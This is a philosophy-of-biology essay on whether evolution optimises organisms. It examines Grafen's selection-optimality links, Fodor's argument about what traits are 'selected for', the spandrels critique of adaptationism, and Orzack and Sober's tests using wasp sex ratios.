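If all the birds do equally well, their success can't covary with anything, so selection doesn't change the frequency of any gene. If some do better than others, there could always be a gene carried only by the more successful birds, and that gene would increase. The absence of scope therefore means that all the birds do equally well, and the absence of potential means that they couldn't do better.

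Grafen expected some readers to find these results obvious, and replied that only those who already assumed a link between selection and optimisation would do so. The aim was to derive that link. The results hold for any number of genes, however the genes interact, and the quantity maximised is the same for every trait. Grafen infers that a bird's liver, heart and brain should work as if they had a common goal, which is the unity of purpose that Okasha looks for in an agent. However, the proof assumes that parents pass on their genes fairly, so it doesn't cover the sperm-killing X chromosome.

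The actor in the programme is the organism, so the proof doesn't support the idea that selection itself is an agent. It also doesn't predict that populations will reach an optimum. Grafen wrote in 2008 that the links do not establish when all members of a population will be optimal, "nor even whether that is to be expected". Grafen thought the links suggested that populations at rest would often be close to optimal. Confirming this, in his view, would require further assumptions about how populations change.

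### Birds that can't lay five

Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that field biologists assume that selection has a wide range of phenotypes to work on and that the genetics doesn't prevent the best one from taking over. Grafen's proof requires neither assumption, so his links would hold even if field biologists were badly wrong. If the birds' development prevented them from laying more than three eggs, the set of strategies would shrink, and a population that laid three would count as optimal.

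Genetics can also prevent a population from staying optimal when the best phenotype requires two different variants of a gene. Suppose AA birds lay three eggs, AB birds lay five and BB birds lay seven. In a population made up entirely of AB birds, every bird is optimal, and there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But a quarter of their offspring will be AA and another quarter BB, and these birds raise only 2.1 chicks each. Selection then keeps the two variants equally common, much as it maintains the sickle-cell variant, so half the birds in every later generation hatch with genes for the wrong clutch size.

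Grafen had published similar cases, and Birch argues that they leave a gap between the links and what field biologists need. The population of AB birds changed within a generation, although it had neither scope nor potential for selection. The stable mixed population that replaced it has both, because its birds differ in success and a new gene that made every carrier lay five eggs would spread. Biologists therefore can't use the links to infer that a population at a stable equilibrium consists of optimal organisms.

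The frequencies of A and B are not changing, so the mixed population has scope for selection only because Grafen counts genes that no organism carries. Okasha and Paternotte say this may seem "a rather devious way" of connecting selection with optimality. They also note that in the 2014 overview Grafen no longer claimed that there must be scope for selection whenever organisms differ in success.

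In that overview, Grafen described cases like the AB birds as exceptional, and expected something close to fitness maximisation outside particular kinds of circumstances. Okasha and Paternotte ask what justifies this expectation, since interactions between genes are common. They find it plausible that the success of optimality research shows such cases to be rare. But then that success would justify the assumption, and the links would add nothing to the justification. This objection seems right. Whether birds end up laying five eggs depends on which mutations arise and how the genes work, and the proof is general because it leaves these things open.

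Grafen also suggested that the links might meet field biologists' needs if they held non-trivially. A statement of the form "if x then y" holds trivially when x is false, and some of the links hold only trivially for populations like the mixed one. But the organisms in any population are either all optimal, all equally short of the optimum, or unequal. Only one of these conditions can be true at a time, so, as Okasha and Paternotte observe, two of the three links that begin with them must hold trivially in every population, even those where selection works perfectly.

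### One generation at a time

Grafen's equations give the change in gene frequencies over one generation. They don't specify how the genes combine in the offspring, so one can't use them again to calculate the change over the next generation. Geneticists call such a model dynamically insufficient.

Birch also objects that the links don't imply steady progress. Each new gene might outcompete its immediate rivals without bringing the organisms any closer to an optimum, as happens in rock-paper-scissors cycles like that of the side-blotched lizards. The 2002 proof excludes cases in which an organism's success depends on what others do, so the lizards are not a counterexample, but they are a good reason not to read the proof as a general claim about the direction of evolution.

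Grafen defends the use of partial information. To complete the dynamics, a biologist would need the genomes of all the parents and enough detail about their eggs and sperm to work out the genomes of all the offspring. This is unrealistic for most of the animals whose behaviour biologists study. Darwin, too, argued from selection to the appearance of design while knowing little about inheritance. Grafen adds that the links are exactly true as far as they go, so a fuller model is very unlikely to produce a different maximand. He accepts that the links must miss any trait whose selection depends on the omitted details, and suggests that the recombination rate may be one such trait.

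Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, largely accept this defence for organisms that don't affect one another's success. If a gene has the same advantage whether it is rare or common, one can tell the direction of selection without knowing the current mix of genes. They think Grafen's result gives a more detailed justification for standard models of behaviour such as searching for food. It also suits features such as eyes and swim bladders, which look well engineered for their physical surroundings. But when success depends on neighbours, the best behaviour can depend on who those neighbours are likely to be. Lehmann and Rousset argue that one can't then predict which behaviour will evolve from a model that treats the make-up of the population as given.

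Grafen replied to the commentaries in the same year and emphatically rejected every claim of substantive technical error. He did not answer the question of whether an optimisation programme is the right way to represent design.

### What the links may be good for

Even if the links don't justify assuming that organisms are optimal, they may help to define fitness, which biologists and philosophers have found surprisingly hard to do. Okasha and Paternotte suggest treating the links as axioms, so that fitness is whatever quantity makes them true, and Grafen welcomed this reading. The link about unequal organisms nearly defines fitness by itself. Suppose two quantities both have the covariance it requires with every possible gene. Their difference then covaries with no possible gene, so it must be the same for every organism, such as 1 extra point for each.

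Gardner, who worked with Grafen on extending the project to groups, values this kind of theory because it identifies the agent and its goal. For instance, it allows biologists to treat a group as an agent if there is little or no selection within the group, as in a group of clones. Using the theory to identify an agent is more modest than using it to support the expectation that organisms will be near-optimal, and the objections about stability weaken this use less.

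Later work on the project has mostly been modest in the same way. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* (2017) extends the mathematics to populations with different classes of organism and fluctuating numbers, but leaves out the links to optimisation programmes in the hope that somebody will find a more direct argument. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) adopt a compromise that Birch had proposed. They accept the technical difficulties in a fully general model, and defend the idea of maximisation because it helps biologists make testable predictions, such as how many eggs a species of bird should lay each year. Biologists still disagree about treating inclusive fitness as the quantity maximised in social behaviour. Even Wild and West, who defend it, call the general claim that organisms appear designed to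 maximise fitness an approximation in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (2026).

Some recent summaries are less cautious. Grimmer (2026) writes that Grafen used the Price equation to prove that natural selection "leads organisms to act as if" they were solving an optimisation programme. Grafen has often described his aim in similar words, but "leads" implies something about where populations end up, which the links don't establish. *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* (2024) is closer to what the proof supports, because it treats near-optimality as an assumption that biologists should check against data and the evolutionary circumstances of each case.

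## Whether there is a fact about what a trait was selected for

The claim that evolution optimised an animal's coat for camouflage implies that camouflage, and not something that always came with it, led to more offspring. This is hard to establish because traits occur together. If the tall plants in a field are also the ones with blue flowers, blueness correlates with having more offspring as strongly as height does. The Price equation then attributes equal selection to both traits, even if flower colour had no effect.

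### Balls in a tube

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to explain the problem. A closed tube contains large red balls, medium-sized yellow ones and small green ones. Disks divide the tube, and the holes in them get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom. There was selection *of* green balls, because they got through, but selection *for* smallness, because a ball's size determined how far it fell.

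In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) extends this to organisms with two definitions. There is selection of a trait if organisms with it are on average fitter than those without it, and selection for a trait if having it *causes* organisms to survive and reproduce better. When hearts spread, there was selection of both pumping and thumping, but presumably selection for pumping only.

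### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that this distinction exposed a fatal flaw in the theory of natural selection. He first made the case in 2007 in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, an essay in the London Review of Books, and developed it in *Against Darwinism* (2008) and in a book with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Both men were atheists and accepted that living things share common ancestors. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

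1. To explain why organisms have a trait, the theory of natural selection must be able to say what the trait was selected for.
2. "Selected for" distinguishes between two properties even when exactly the same organisms have both.
3. Which of the two was selected for depends on what would have happened if they had come apart.
4. Only two things could settle that: the intentions of a mind that does the selecting, or laws about which traits win.
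5. Natural selection has no mind.
6. There are no such laws, because almost any trait helps in some circumstances and does harm in others.
7. The theory therefore can't say what any trait was selected for, and fails to explain why organisms have the traits they do.

Fodor gives the example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where it lives, the small black dots in the air are nearly always flies, so a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots eat the same meals. Were frogs selected for snapping at flies or at dots? Polar bears raise a similar question, because they are white and also match the snow. Fodor saw no way to tell from the theory of natural selection which of the two traits was selected for.

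We can find out what a breeder is selecting for by asking her. Fodor imagines a grandmother who grows zinnias to sell. The flowers that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price and may know nothing about roots. Natural selection has no breeder to ask, and Fodor complained that popular writers on evolution put Mother Nature or selfish genes in that role. He held that a metaphor is acceptable in science only if someone can replace it with a literal statement when asked. Even people who reject his conclusion can accept this demand.

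### Causes without a chooser

Most critics attacked the fourth step. The toy has no mind, but it sorts balls by size and not by colour. Fodor granted something like this in 2008, and said that the toy's structure made it true. Sober asks why the structure of an environment can't do the same for organisms.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also objected that a sieve doesn't itself determine which items count as selected. A cook sifting flour wants what falls through, while a prospector panning for gold wants what stays behind. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, agrees that somebody has to stipulate whether reaching the bottom counts as being selected. But whichever end we choose, a ball's size affects where it ends up and its colour doesn't. In nature nobody has to stipulate which outcome counts, because natural selection is by definition about survival and reproduction.

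*It Got Eaten* (Godfrey-Smith 2010) starts with a single death. Suppose a gene gives an animal a conspicuous coat and also changes the colour of an internal organ. A predator notices the animal because of its coat and eats it. The coat contributed to the death and the organ's colour did not, although every animal with that coat also has that organ colour. If we can draw this distinction for one animal, we can draw it for a thousand, and we can describe the whole episode without using the word "selection". Animals with the duller coat left more offspring because predators missed them, and the organ colour that accompanies the duller coat became more common because the same gene affects both traits.

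Fodor objected that selection didn't consider what would happen to white bears on dark ground when it coloured polar bears. On Godfrey-Smith's account it didn't need to, because the statement that the animal would have lived with a different coat and the same organ summarises what we learned by studying the predator.

Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made much the same reply in a 2010 review of the book. Kitcher and the biologist Jerry Coyne had earlier imagined that, by chance, all the paler bears were born on a Thursday. Nobody would conclude that bears were selected for their day of birth, because it did not help them catch seals.

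Dennett's reply was less effective. He pointed out that there can be by-products, such as the spaces between arches, only if something else was selected for. Fodor answered that arches have an architect, and that he was asking whether the distinction still makes sense without one.

In replies written for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini said that their critics had misread them. They accepted that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes reproductive success, and that scientists can often discover it. They objected that the theory of natural selection doesn't supply this fact. They also rejected Sober's definition of "selected for" as "caused reproductive success". They argued that, under this definition, saying a trait was selected for because it caused reproductive success is as empty as saying John is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man.

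That sentence would be empty, but biologists are usually trying to explain why a trait is common now. "Most of these mice are dark because dark mice escaped more owls and passed on their colour" is not true by definition. It could be false if, for instance, the dark mice had arrived from elsewhere. The theory can't identify the cause in a particular case without evidence about that case, but this is no more a defect than the absence of the moon's mass from the theory of gravity.

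The sixth step is little better. Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why many species produce about as many sons as daughters. Suppose a generation of 60 males and 40 females mates at random and has 240 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 4 offspring each and the females average 6. Parents who have more daughters than usual will therefore have more grandchildren, provided that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. Sober considers this a law about selection for a trait, although he thinks it is a mathematical truth when stated carefully. Biologists would call it a model.

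Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that the law of gravity needs only masses and distances, whereas laws about fitness would need an entry for every kind of creature and every kind of environment. Fisher's model needs no such entries, because it applies to any species that meets its conditions. But few models are so general, and Sober agrees that there isn't much to say about what all cases of selection have in common. He regards the theory as a collection of such models, linked by general rules about what happens to a trait once selection acts on it.

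### Light mice and dark mice

When two traits don't always occur together, statistics can help to separate them. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published the standard method in 1983. Suppose that deep-beaked birds tend to have long beaks as well, with a correlation of *r*, and that we compare the survivors of a drought with the whole population. If *D* and *L* are the amounts by which the survivors' beaks are deeper and longer than average, in standard deviations, then

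D = d + rl

L = rd + l

where *d* and *l* measure selection on depth and length themselves. If r is 0.5, D is 0.09 and L is 0.03, then d is 0.10 and l is −0.02. As in the earlier example of Lande's equation, there was selection of long beaks but selection for short ones.

If the correlation is perfect, r is 1 and both equations become D = d + l. A total of 0.08 could then come entirely from depth, entirely from length, or from an effect of 0.10 for one and −0.02 for the other. This is Fodor's problem in mathematical form, and more data from the same birds won't solve it. Even with a weaker correlation, the method can give the wrong answer if the researchers didn't measure a third trait that matters.

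An experimenter can break the correlation, as Malte Andersson did by gluing feathers to widowbirds' tails. The philosopher Tim Lewens suggested dyeing polar bears green. If they did just as well, that would be evidence that their fur had been selected for warmth and not for colour. But if they did worse, we still couldn't tell whether being white or matching the snow mattered, because the dye removes both. Separating the two would require changing the background as well.

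In 2010, Sacha Vignieri, Joanna Larson and Hopi Hoekstra tested whether predators respond to a mouse's paleness itself or to how well it matches the ground. In Florida, the mouse *Peromyscus polionotus* is pale on the beaches and dark inland. The researchers painted modelling-clay mice pale or dark and put both kinds in both habitats. Dark models fared worse on the beaches and pale models fared worse inland, with about three-quarters of all attacks falling on models that didn't match their background. If paleness itself attracted or deterred predators, pale models should have fared worse or better than dark ones in both habitats.

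Rowan Barrett, Hoekstra and colleagues (2019) used live deer mice, which, unlike clay ones, can breed and pass on their colour. In Nebraska, some populations of these mice live on pale sand and others on dark soil. The researchers built eight enclosures, each 50 metres square, four on each kind of ground, and stocked them with 481 wild mice from both pale and dark ground. Over the following months, the survivors on sand were on average paler than the mice released there, and the survivors on dark soil were darker. Survival was also associated with a small mutation in a pigment gene called *Agouti*. When the researchers put the mutated gene into laboratory mice, it made their coats lighter.

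The two experiments compensate for each other's weaknesses. Mice caught on sand might have survived better there for some other reason, such as how they dig, and the enclosure experiment alone can't fully rule this out. The clay models had no behavior, so only their appearance could have mattered to predators.

Sometimes one gene has two useful effects. Dark peppered moths became common in industrial Britain, where soot had blackened the trees and birds could easily spot pale moths. Richard Lewontin pointed out in the New York Review of Books that caterpillars of the dark form also survive slightly better, which wing colour can't explain because caterpillars don't yet have wings. Camouflage therefore can't be the whole explanation for the dark form's spread, but it was probably the larger part, because the dark form became rare again after the air grew cleaner. An advantage that caterpillars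 had in all conditions wouldn't explain that decline.

### Properties that never come apart

On snow, a bear matches its background *by* being white, so whiteness and matching are not related in the way that a coat and an internal organ are. Coyne and Kitcher described a chain of causes that runs from a change in DNA to different proteins, paler fur, a better match with the snow, and more seals caught. Every link contributed to the bears' success, and Coyne and Kitcher saw no need to choose one as the thing selected for.

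Pale fur helped mice on sand and harmed them on dark soil, while matching the ground helped them on both. "Selected for matching" therefore still holds more widely than "selected for paleness", and is a better guide to what would happen on new ground. But this is a fact about what predators do, and it would be equally true if no mouse had ever left the beach.

The frog is a similar case. Pigliucci (2010), in *What Darwin Got Wrong by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini*, says that there was selection for catching flies but only selection of snapping at small dark objects. This seems half right. Flies mattered because they were food, and a black pellet would not have fed a frog. But frogs caught flies by snapping at small dark moving things, so that behavior was also a cause of the frogs' success. Philosophers who try to derive the content of an animal's perceptions from its evolutionary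 history disagree about which of these causes determines the content. Ruth Millikan thinks the frog's brain signals the presence of food, and Karen Neander thinks it signals something small, dark and moving.

Dennett doubted in 1987 that there is always a fact about what a trait was selected for. He imagined a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Whether the machine makes a mistake when it accepts the local coin depends on what people now use it for, not on anything inside it. Dennett held that natural selection gives an animal's states no more exact a meaning than people's use gives the machine's states.

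So some indeterminacy remains, though much less than Fodor's argument needed. The history of selection can rule out being born on a Thursday and having a hidden organ of a particular colour as traits that were selected for, since neither affected how many offspring an organism had. It can't determine whether frogs were selected for catching "flies", "insects" or "food" if every insect the ancestral frogs met was a fly and every fly was edible. A biologist can find out by experiment how frogs would fare among pellets, but not which of these descriptions evolution intended, because it intended none of them.

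### Whether anything is selected for fitness

People often say that evolution optimised organisms for fitness, or for reproduction in general. By Sober's definition, there is selection for high fitness only if high fitness causes organisms to reproduce more. But fitness is expected reproductive output, so it is hard to see how it could also be a cause of reproduction.

Suppose a dark mouse on dark soil has a 50 per cent chance of living long enough to breed, and would then raise six pups. Its fitness is 3. A pale mouse on the same soil has a 40 per cent chance and would raise the same number, so its fitness is 2.4. The pale mouse's fitness is lower because owls see it more easily. Once we have accounted for the owls, the dark mouse's higher fitness has no further effect on its number of pups. Bacteria that resist an antibiotic may have the same 25 per cent advantage over their rivals for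 a different reason. Fitness lets us compare the two cases, but it summarises the causes in each and is not a further cause. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI, makes a point close to this when he calls genetic fitness a measure of selection and not its target.

Some philosophers define fitness as a propensity, an organism's tendency to leave offspring whether or not it actually leaves any. Fragility is a similar tendency, and we can correctly say that a glass broke because it was fragile. In the same sense, we could say that dark mice had more pups because they were fitter. But every case of selection would then be selection for fitness, so we could never use the phrase to distinguish one case from another.

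Selection could favour a desire for descendants if animals with this desire left more offspring than animals without it. The desire would be a trait like any other, and researchers would have to show that some animal has it.

### Whether selection is itself a cause

All this concerns what causes individual organisms to succeed. A separate question is whether natural selection, the resulting change in the population, is itself a cause of anything. Sober thinks it is, and compares it to a force. In physics, one law gives the strength of gravity from the masses involved, another gives the strength of an electrical force, and F = ma gives the effect of any force on a body's motion. Similarly, Fisher's model describes one source of selection, and the equations of population genetics give the effects of selection from any source, alone or combined with mutation and migration.

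Two papers in 2002 challenged this view, one by Mohan Matthen and André Ariew, the other by Denis Walsh, Lewens and Ariew. They argued that the real causes are the births, deaths and matings of individual organisms, and that "selection" names a statistical trend in the results. If a hundred coin tosses produce 52 heads, something caused each toss to land as it did, but no extra force pushed the total towards 52.

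Larry Shapiro and Sober replied in 2007 that a property of a whole population can be a cause even though it depends entirely on individuals. Similarly, the temperature of a gas depends on how its molecules are moving, but heating the gas still makes it expand. Barrett and colleagues did something like heating the gas when they put similar mixtures of mice on different soils and got populations of different colours. A defender of the statistical view can answer that the soil changed what happened to each mouse, and that adding up the deaths already accounts for the result.

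No experiment on the mice seems able to decide between these descriptions, since both sides expect the same mice to survive. They disagree about whether a sum of causes is itself a cause. The statistical view makes it harder to take "selection designed the mouse's coat" literally, because on that view there is nothing beyond the individual events to do the designing. It doesn't refute McShea, whose theory requires only that surroundings steer a lineage, not that selection be a separate force. Sober's view doesn't show that selection has a goal either, since he compares selection to gravity, which has no goal.

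## The critique of adaptationism and the attempts to test it

Some inherited features have no function. The colour of an internal organ, for example, can spread just because the gene that produces it also improves an animal's camouflage. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused fellow biologists of neglecting such possibilities. They objected to what they called the adaptationist programme, in which biologists treat nearly every feature of an organism as something selection designed for a purpose.

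### A dome on four arches

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Anyone who puts a dome on four such arches gets these spaces, and the artists at St Mark's made good use of them. Each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water from a pitcher into the narrowing corner. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold them.

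Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often divide an organism into traits and look for a purpose for each one, although the division may be wrong. The human chin looks like a separate part, but it results from the growth of two neighbouring regions of the jaw, so it may have no purpose of its own. When a trait turns out not to be the best possible, these biologists call it a compromise that serves the organism as a whole. Gould and Lewontin compared such biologists to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who could explain even venereal disease as necessary to the best of all possible worlds.

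Gould and Lewontin's best example of adaptationist reasoning is a study of jealousy in mountain bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser extent, their mates the first time, but were much less aggressive after the eggs were laid. Barash's explanation was that a male has more to lose from a rival before there are eggs. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had come to recognise the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs appeared.

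Other researchers then tried a similar experiment on eastern bluebirds, and the males never attacked their mates. They conjectured that females were scarcer in this species, so a male who drove his mate away would have trouble finding another, and concluded that both studies agreed with evolutionary theory. The conjecture may be true, but if biologists accept a new story whenever the old one fails, they will never find out that a trait has no purpose.

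Adaptive stories can fail when someone checks the details. The philosopher Herbert Spencer once told Francis Galton that the ridges on our fingertips must protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands, which he thought lay in the valleys between the ridges. Galton replied that the argument was beautiful, but the openings are on top of the ridges.

### Features that are not for anything

Gould and Lewontin didn't deny the importance of selection. Like Darwin, they considered it the most important cause of evolutionary change but not the only one. They listed five alternatives to the idea that selection shaped a trait for its present use:

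- Chance can change a population without any selection, and can even make a less fit variant universal.
- A trait may change because selection acted on something else. Some mites, flies and beetles reproduce while they are still larvae, probably because selection favoured breeding quickly. Their larval features came with this and need no separate purpose.
- Selection and good design can come apart. A mutation that doubled the number of eggs an animal laid would spread, but if food were limited, no more young would survive than before. Conversely, corals often suit the local currents because the water shapes them as they grow, and genetically identical parts of one colony can take different forms.
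- Populations may solve the same problem in different ways, none of them better than the others. Snails of the genus *Cerion* on windy Bahamian coasts have white, thick, squat shells, but they develop these shells in at least 12 different ways.
- A feature may have acquired its use after it already existed. Even if blushing is useful, that doesn't explain why blood is red.

These alternatives matter for goal talk because they can make a sentence about optimisation false. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher thought that the pattern of slanting lines on many clam shells was a by-product of the way shells grow. In some species nobody can see the pattern, because the clams live buried in sediment or a thick outer layer covers their shells. In one unusual species, a similar pattern forms translucent windows above algae that live inside the clam.

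"Evolution optimised the pattern for letting in light" may be roughly true of the clam with windows. But if Seilacher was right, no sentence of the form "Evolution optimised the pattern for X" is true of the buried clams. Reading "optimised" as a metaphor doesn't make such a sentence true. It would then mean that clams with the pattern left more offspring because of something the pattern did, which would also be false.

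### The replies

Queller (1995) called the spandrels paper a manifesto and a "rhetorical masterpiece", and thought others had already answered its arguments. Ernst Mayr had replied in 1983 that biologists keep asking what organs are for because the question is productive. He exaggerated in crediting it with "every advance in physiology", but William Harvey did discover that the blood circulates partly by asking what the valves in veins were for.

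Mayr also maintained that all five alternatives were ultimately based on natural selection. This can't be right about change by chance alone. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, thinks Mayr missed the point of the other alternatives as well. Selection is part of why some mites breed as larvae, but a biologist who wants to know why they have those particular larval features also needs to know how mites develop.

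Daniel Dennett's defence, also from 1983, compared adaptationism with the intentional stance. When a sensible person says something absurd, we usually look for a belief that would make sense of it before deciding that the person is irrational. Dennett thought biologists should be equally slow to decide that a trait is useless. This is a good reason to try a second adaptive explanation after the first has failed, but not a reason to believe the second one. We can ask a person whether we have understood them, but to find out whether female eastern bluebirds are scarce, someone would have to count the birds.

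In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett argued that the builders of St Mark's could have filled the corners under the dome in several ways, and probably chose smooth curved surfaces because they were good for mosaics. If so, the shape of the spandrels did have a purpose, although something had to fill the corners. Dennett also wrote that adaptationist thinking "is not optional" in biology. In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (2001), Godfrey-Smith considers this claim rash, because Kant had been just as sure that nobody would ever explain a blade of grass without design.

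Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith offered a different defence in 1990. They held that biologists who build an optimality model assume that animals are optimal, rather than testing it, so that they can test the model's other assumptions, such as what the animal can do and what it gains by doing it. For example, William Hamilton's formula for parasitic wasps implies that a mother alone on a host should have no sons, but real mothers in this situation do have some. The obvious explanation is that the formula leaves out the daughters' need for at least one male to mate with, not that the wasps are making a mistake.

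This is a reasonable way to do research, but someone who assumes that wasps are optimal can't then cite a successful model as evidence that evolution optimised them. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, thinks biologists seldom need such a strong conclusion. They usually want to represent the part selection played, and a model can do this well even if other causes also affected the outcome.

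### Three claims under one name

Godfrey-Smith thinks the two sides often argued at cross purposes because "adaptationism" can mean three things. Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful, and the variation it works on so plentiful, that one can predict most of the results of evolution from selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism is the claim that the apparent design of organisms is the big question in biology and that selection is the answer. Methodological adaptationism is the advice that biologists should approach organisms by looking for good design.

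A person can accept any of these without the others. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Richard Dawkins, at least some of the time, accepts the explanatory claim but not the empirical one. If selection caused only 1 per cent of all changes in DNA, Dawkins could answer that this 1 per cent built eyes and wings. A biologist who thought that selection caused nearly everything might still find the family tree of species a more important subject than design. The biologist George Williams relied heavily on selection in his explanations but warned colleagues not to call anything an adaptation unless they had to, which goes against the methodological advice. Someone who doubts the power of selection may still start by calculating the optimum, because a real animal's departures from it can reveal what other causes were involved.

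The empirical claim matters most to people who think evolution literally has goals. Daniel McShea's theory requires lineages to reach similar ends from different starting points, and Godfrey-Smith proposes testing the power of selection in much the same way. If selection is strong enough to override history, a species should resemble another that lives the same way, even if its closer relatives live differently. Dolphins are more closely related to cows than to sharks but are shaped like sharks. No biologist expects this of every trait, since dolphins still breathe air.

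Explanatory adaptationism fits best with goal talk about the products of evolution. It starts from the observation that organisms look designed, and on the selected-effects account "eyes are for seeing" can be literally true even if most evolutionary change has nothing to do with selection. Methodological adaptationism is close to Andy Gardner's version of the as-if reading, in which biologists think about agents because it helps them make discoveries. Someone who regards all goal talk as metaphor could also accept methodological adaptationism, and even all three claims.

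Novick disagrees with Godfrey-Smith's division and argues that the explanatory claim supports the other two. Suppose that selection took a trait to the best of the available variants. We may still ask why only those variants were available, and the answer may lie in how the organism develops. Anyone who says without qualification that selection explains the trait is treating that question as unimportant. Novick is right that many adaptationists have done this. But Novick also calls a view adaptationist only if it excludes rival approaches to evolution, and that definition partly guarantees the conclusion. The more modest claim that selection took the trait to the best available variant is still about the world and can be true or false.

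### A proposal for a test

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, wanted to settle the empirical question by studying one trait at a time. They distinguished three things that a biologist might claim about a trait:

- Selection played some role in its evolution. This can be true even if the role is negligible. If a variant has an advantage of one in 100,000 in a population of 1,000, chance will almost entirely determine what happens to it.
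- Selection was an important cause. This is true of the sickle-cell variant, although inheritance prevents everyone from having the best combination of genes.
- Selection is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is locally optimal. "Locally" means that it is the best of the variants open to that kind of organism, so it doesn't matter that elephants can't escape from lions by flying.

Orzack and Sober defined adaptationism as the view that the strongest of these claims is true of most traits above the molecular level. To test it for a particular trait, a biologist builds a model that includes only selection and background facts about the organism. The model must predict the right numbers, not just the right trend. The biologist must also measure individuals repeatedly, or compare families, and show that they all fit the prediction equally well.

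The requirement about individuals is there because a population's average can hide how its members behave. An even mix of hawks and doves can mean that each animal fights half the time, or that half the animals always fight and the other half never do. Orzack and Sober count the behaviour as optimal only if each animal sometimes fights and sometimes doesn't, because otherwise selection doesn't explain why one animal fights and another doesn't. Godfrey-Smith would count either population as a success for selection.

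Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets of studies that met their requirements. One was about the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female either digs a nest or enters one that another female has dug, stocks it with katydids (relatives of crickets) and tries to lay an egg there. She makes this choice about a dozen times in her six weeks of adult life. Jane Brockmann, Dawkins and Alan Grafen worked out what mix of digging and entering would be stable. The wasps' behaviour matched the prediction in New Hampshire, where individual females did not differ detectably in how often they dug or entered, but the same model failed in Michigan.

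### Sons and daughters

The other set of studies tested versions of Hamilton's theory of the sex ratio. Hamilton's formula comes from the expression for how many grandchildren a mother has when n mothers share a host. If she has a share x of sons, each of the others has a share s, and T = x + (n − 1)s, that expression shortens to

1 − 2x + nx/T

Its slope as x changes is −2 + n(n − 1)s/T². If she has the same share of sons as the others, T is ns and the slope becomes −2 + (n − 1)/(ns). She can't do better by changing her share when the slope is zero, which gives

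s = (n − 1)/2n

When two mothers lay in the same host, the stable share of sons is 25 per cent. Suppose each lays 20 eggs and the second has 5 sons and 15 daughters. If the first does the same, her daughters produce 15 broods and her sons father half of all 30 broods, for a total of 30. If she has 10 sons instead, her daughters produce only 10 broods and her sons father two-thirds of 25, for a total of 26.7. With only 2 sons, the total is 27.4.

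The prediction needs a small correction for real wasps. Their sons hatch from unfertilised eggs, and mating between brothers and sisters makes mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons. Allowing for this lowers the predicted share of sons for two mothers from 25 to about 21 per cent. The difference matters in a test of exact numbers, but hardly matters in a test of whether the share of sons rises with the number of mothers.

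Biologists have often judged by eye how well data fit a model's predictions. Orzack and Sober collected three opinions of data that John Werren published in 1980 on the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. One textbook said that the data met the predictions "with incredible precision". Another invited readers to notice the close fit, but its graph left out some of the worst-fitting points. The third opinion was that the data showed a great deal of scatter.

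In studies published in 1990 and 1991, Steven Orzack and colleagues compared 12 strains of the same wasp species, each descended from a single female from one natural population. They measured how many sons the wasps had when alone, when another wasp had already used the host, and when different numbers of females were laying together. Most strains followed the predicted trends, but their sex ratios did not match the predicted values. For females laying together, a perfect match between the order of the predicted and observed sex ratios would have given a correlation of 1, but the results for every strain were statistically incompatible with even 0.95. Some strains also fitted the predictions better than others.

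Orzack and Sober concluded that selection had been an important cause of the wasps' sex ratios but that the evidence didn't support calling them optimal. They thought it likely, though unproven, that the wasps' genetics had prevented selection from producing the best behaviour in every strain. Another possible explanation is that selection had too little opportunity to improve some of the responses. In 1987 Allen Herre reported that fig wasps adjust their sex ratios more accurately in species where the number of mothers in a fig varies a lot. Wasps whose ancestors rarely shared a host with nine others may respond badly when they share one with that many in a laboratory.

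The *Nasonia* results support a modest as-if reading of goal talk. A biologist who imagines a mother trying to have as many grandchildren as possible will usually predict the trend correctly but often get the number wrong, with larger errors for some families than others.

### Objections to the test

Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher argued in 1996 that Orzack and Sober's test favours adaptationism. Under the test's main rule, a model with only selection succeeds if it fits the data, even if a model with only some other cause would fit equally well. The human sex ratio shows how this could happen. Selection favours roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters, but a man's sperm would produce equal numbers anyway if half carried an X chromosome and half a Y. Orzack and Sober thought they could tell these explanations apart, because slightly more boys than girls are born and the numbers become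 equal only at about the age when people start having children. They also said that biologists need more evidence when rival models fit equally well, but they hadn't included this requirement in the rule.

Godfrey-Smith suggests fixing the rule by comparing models of similar complexity. One might describe selection in detail, another might describe chance in detail, and a third might include a little of each. The comparison would support empirical adaptationism if models based on selection fitted best in most cases.

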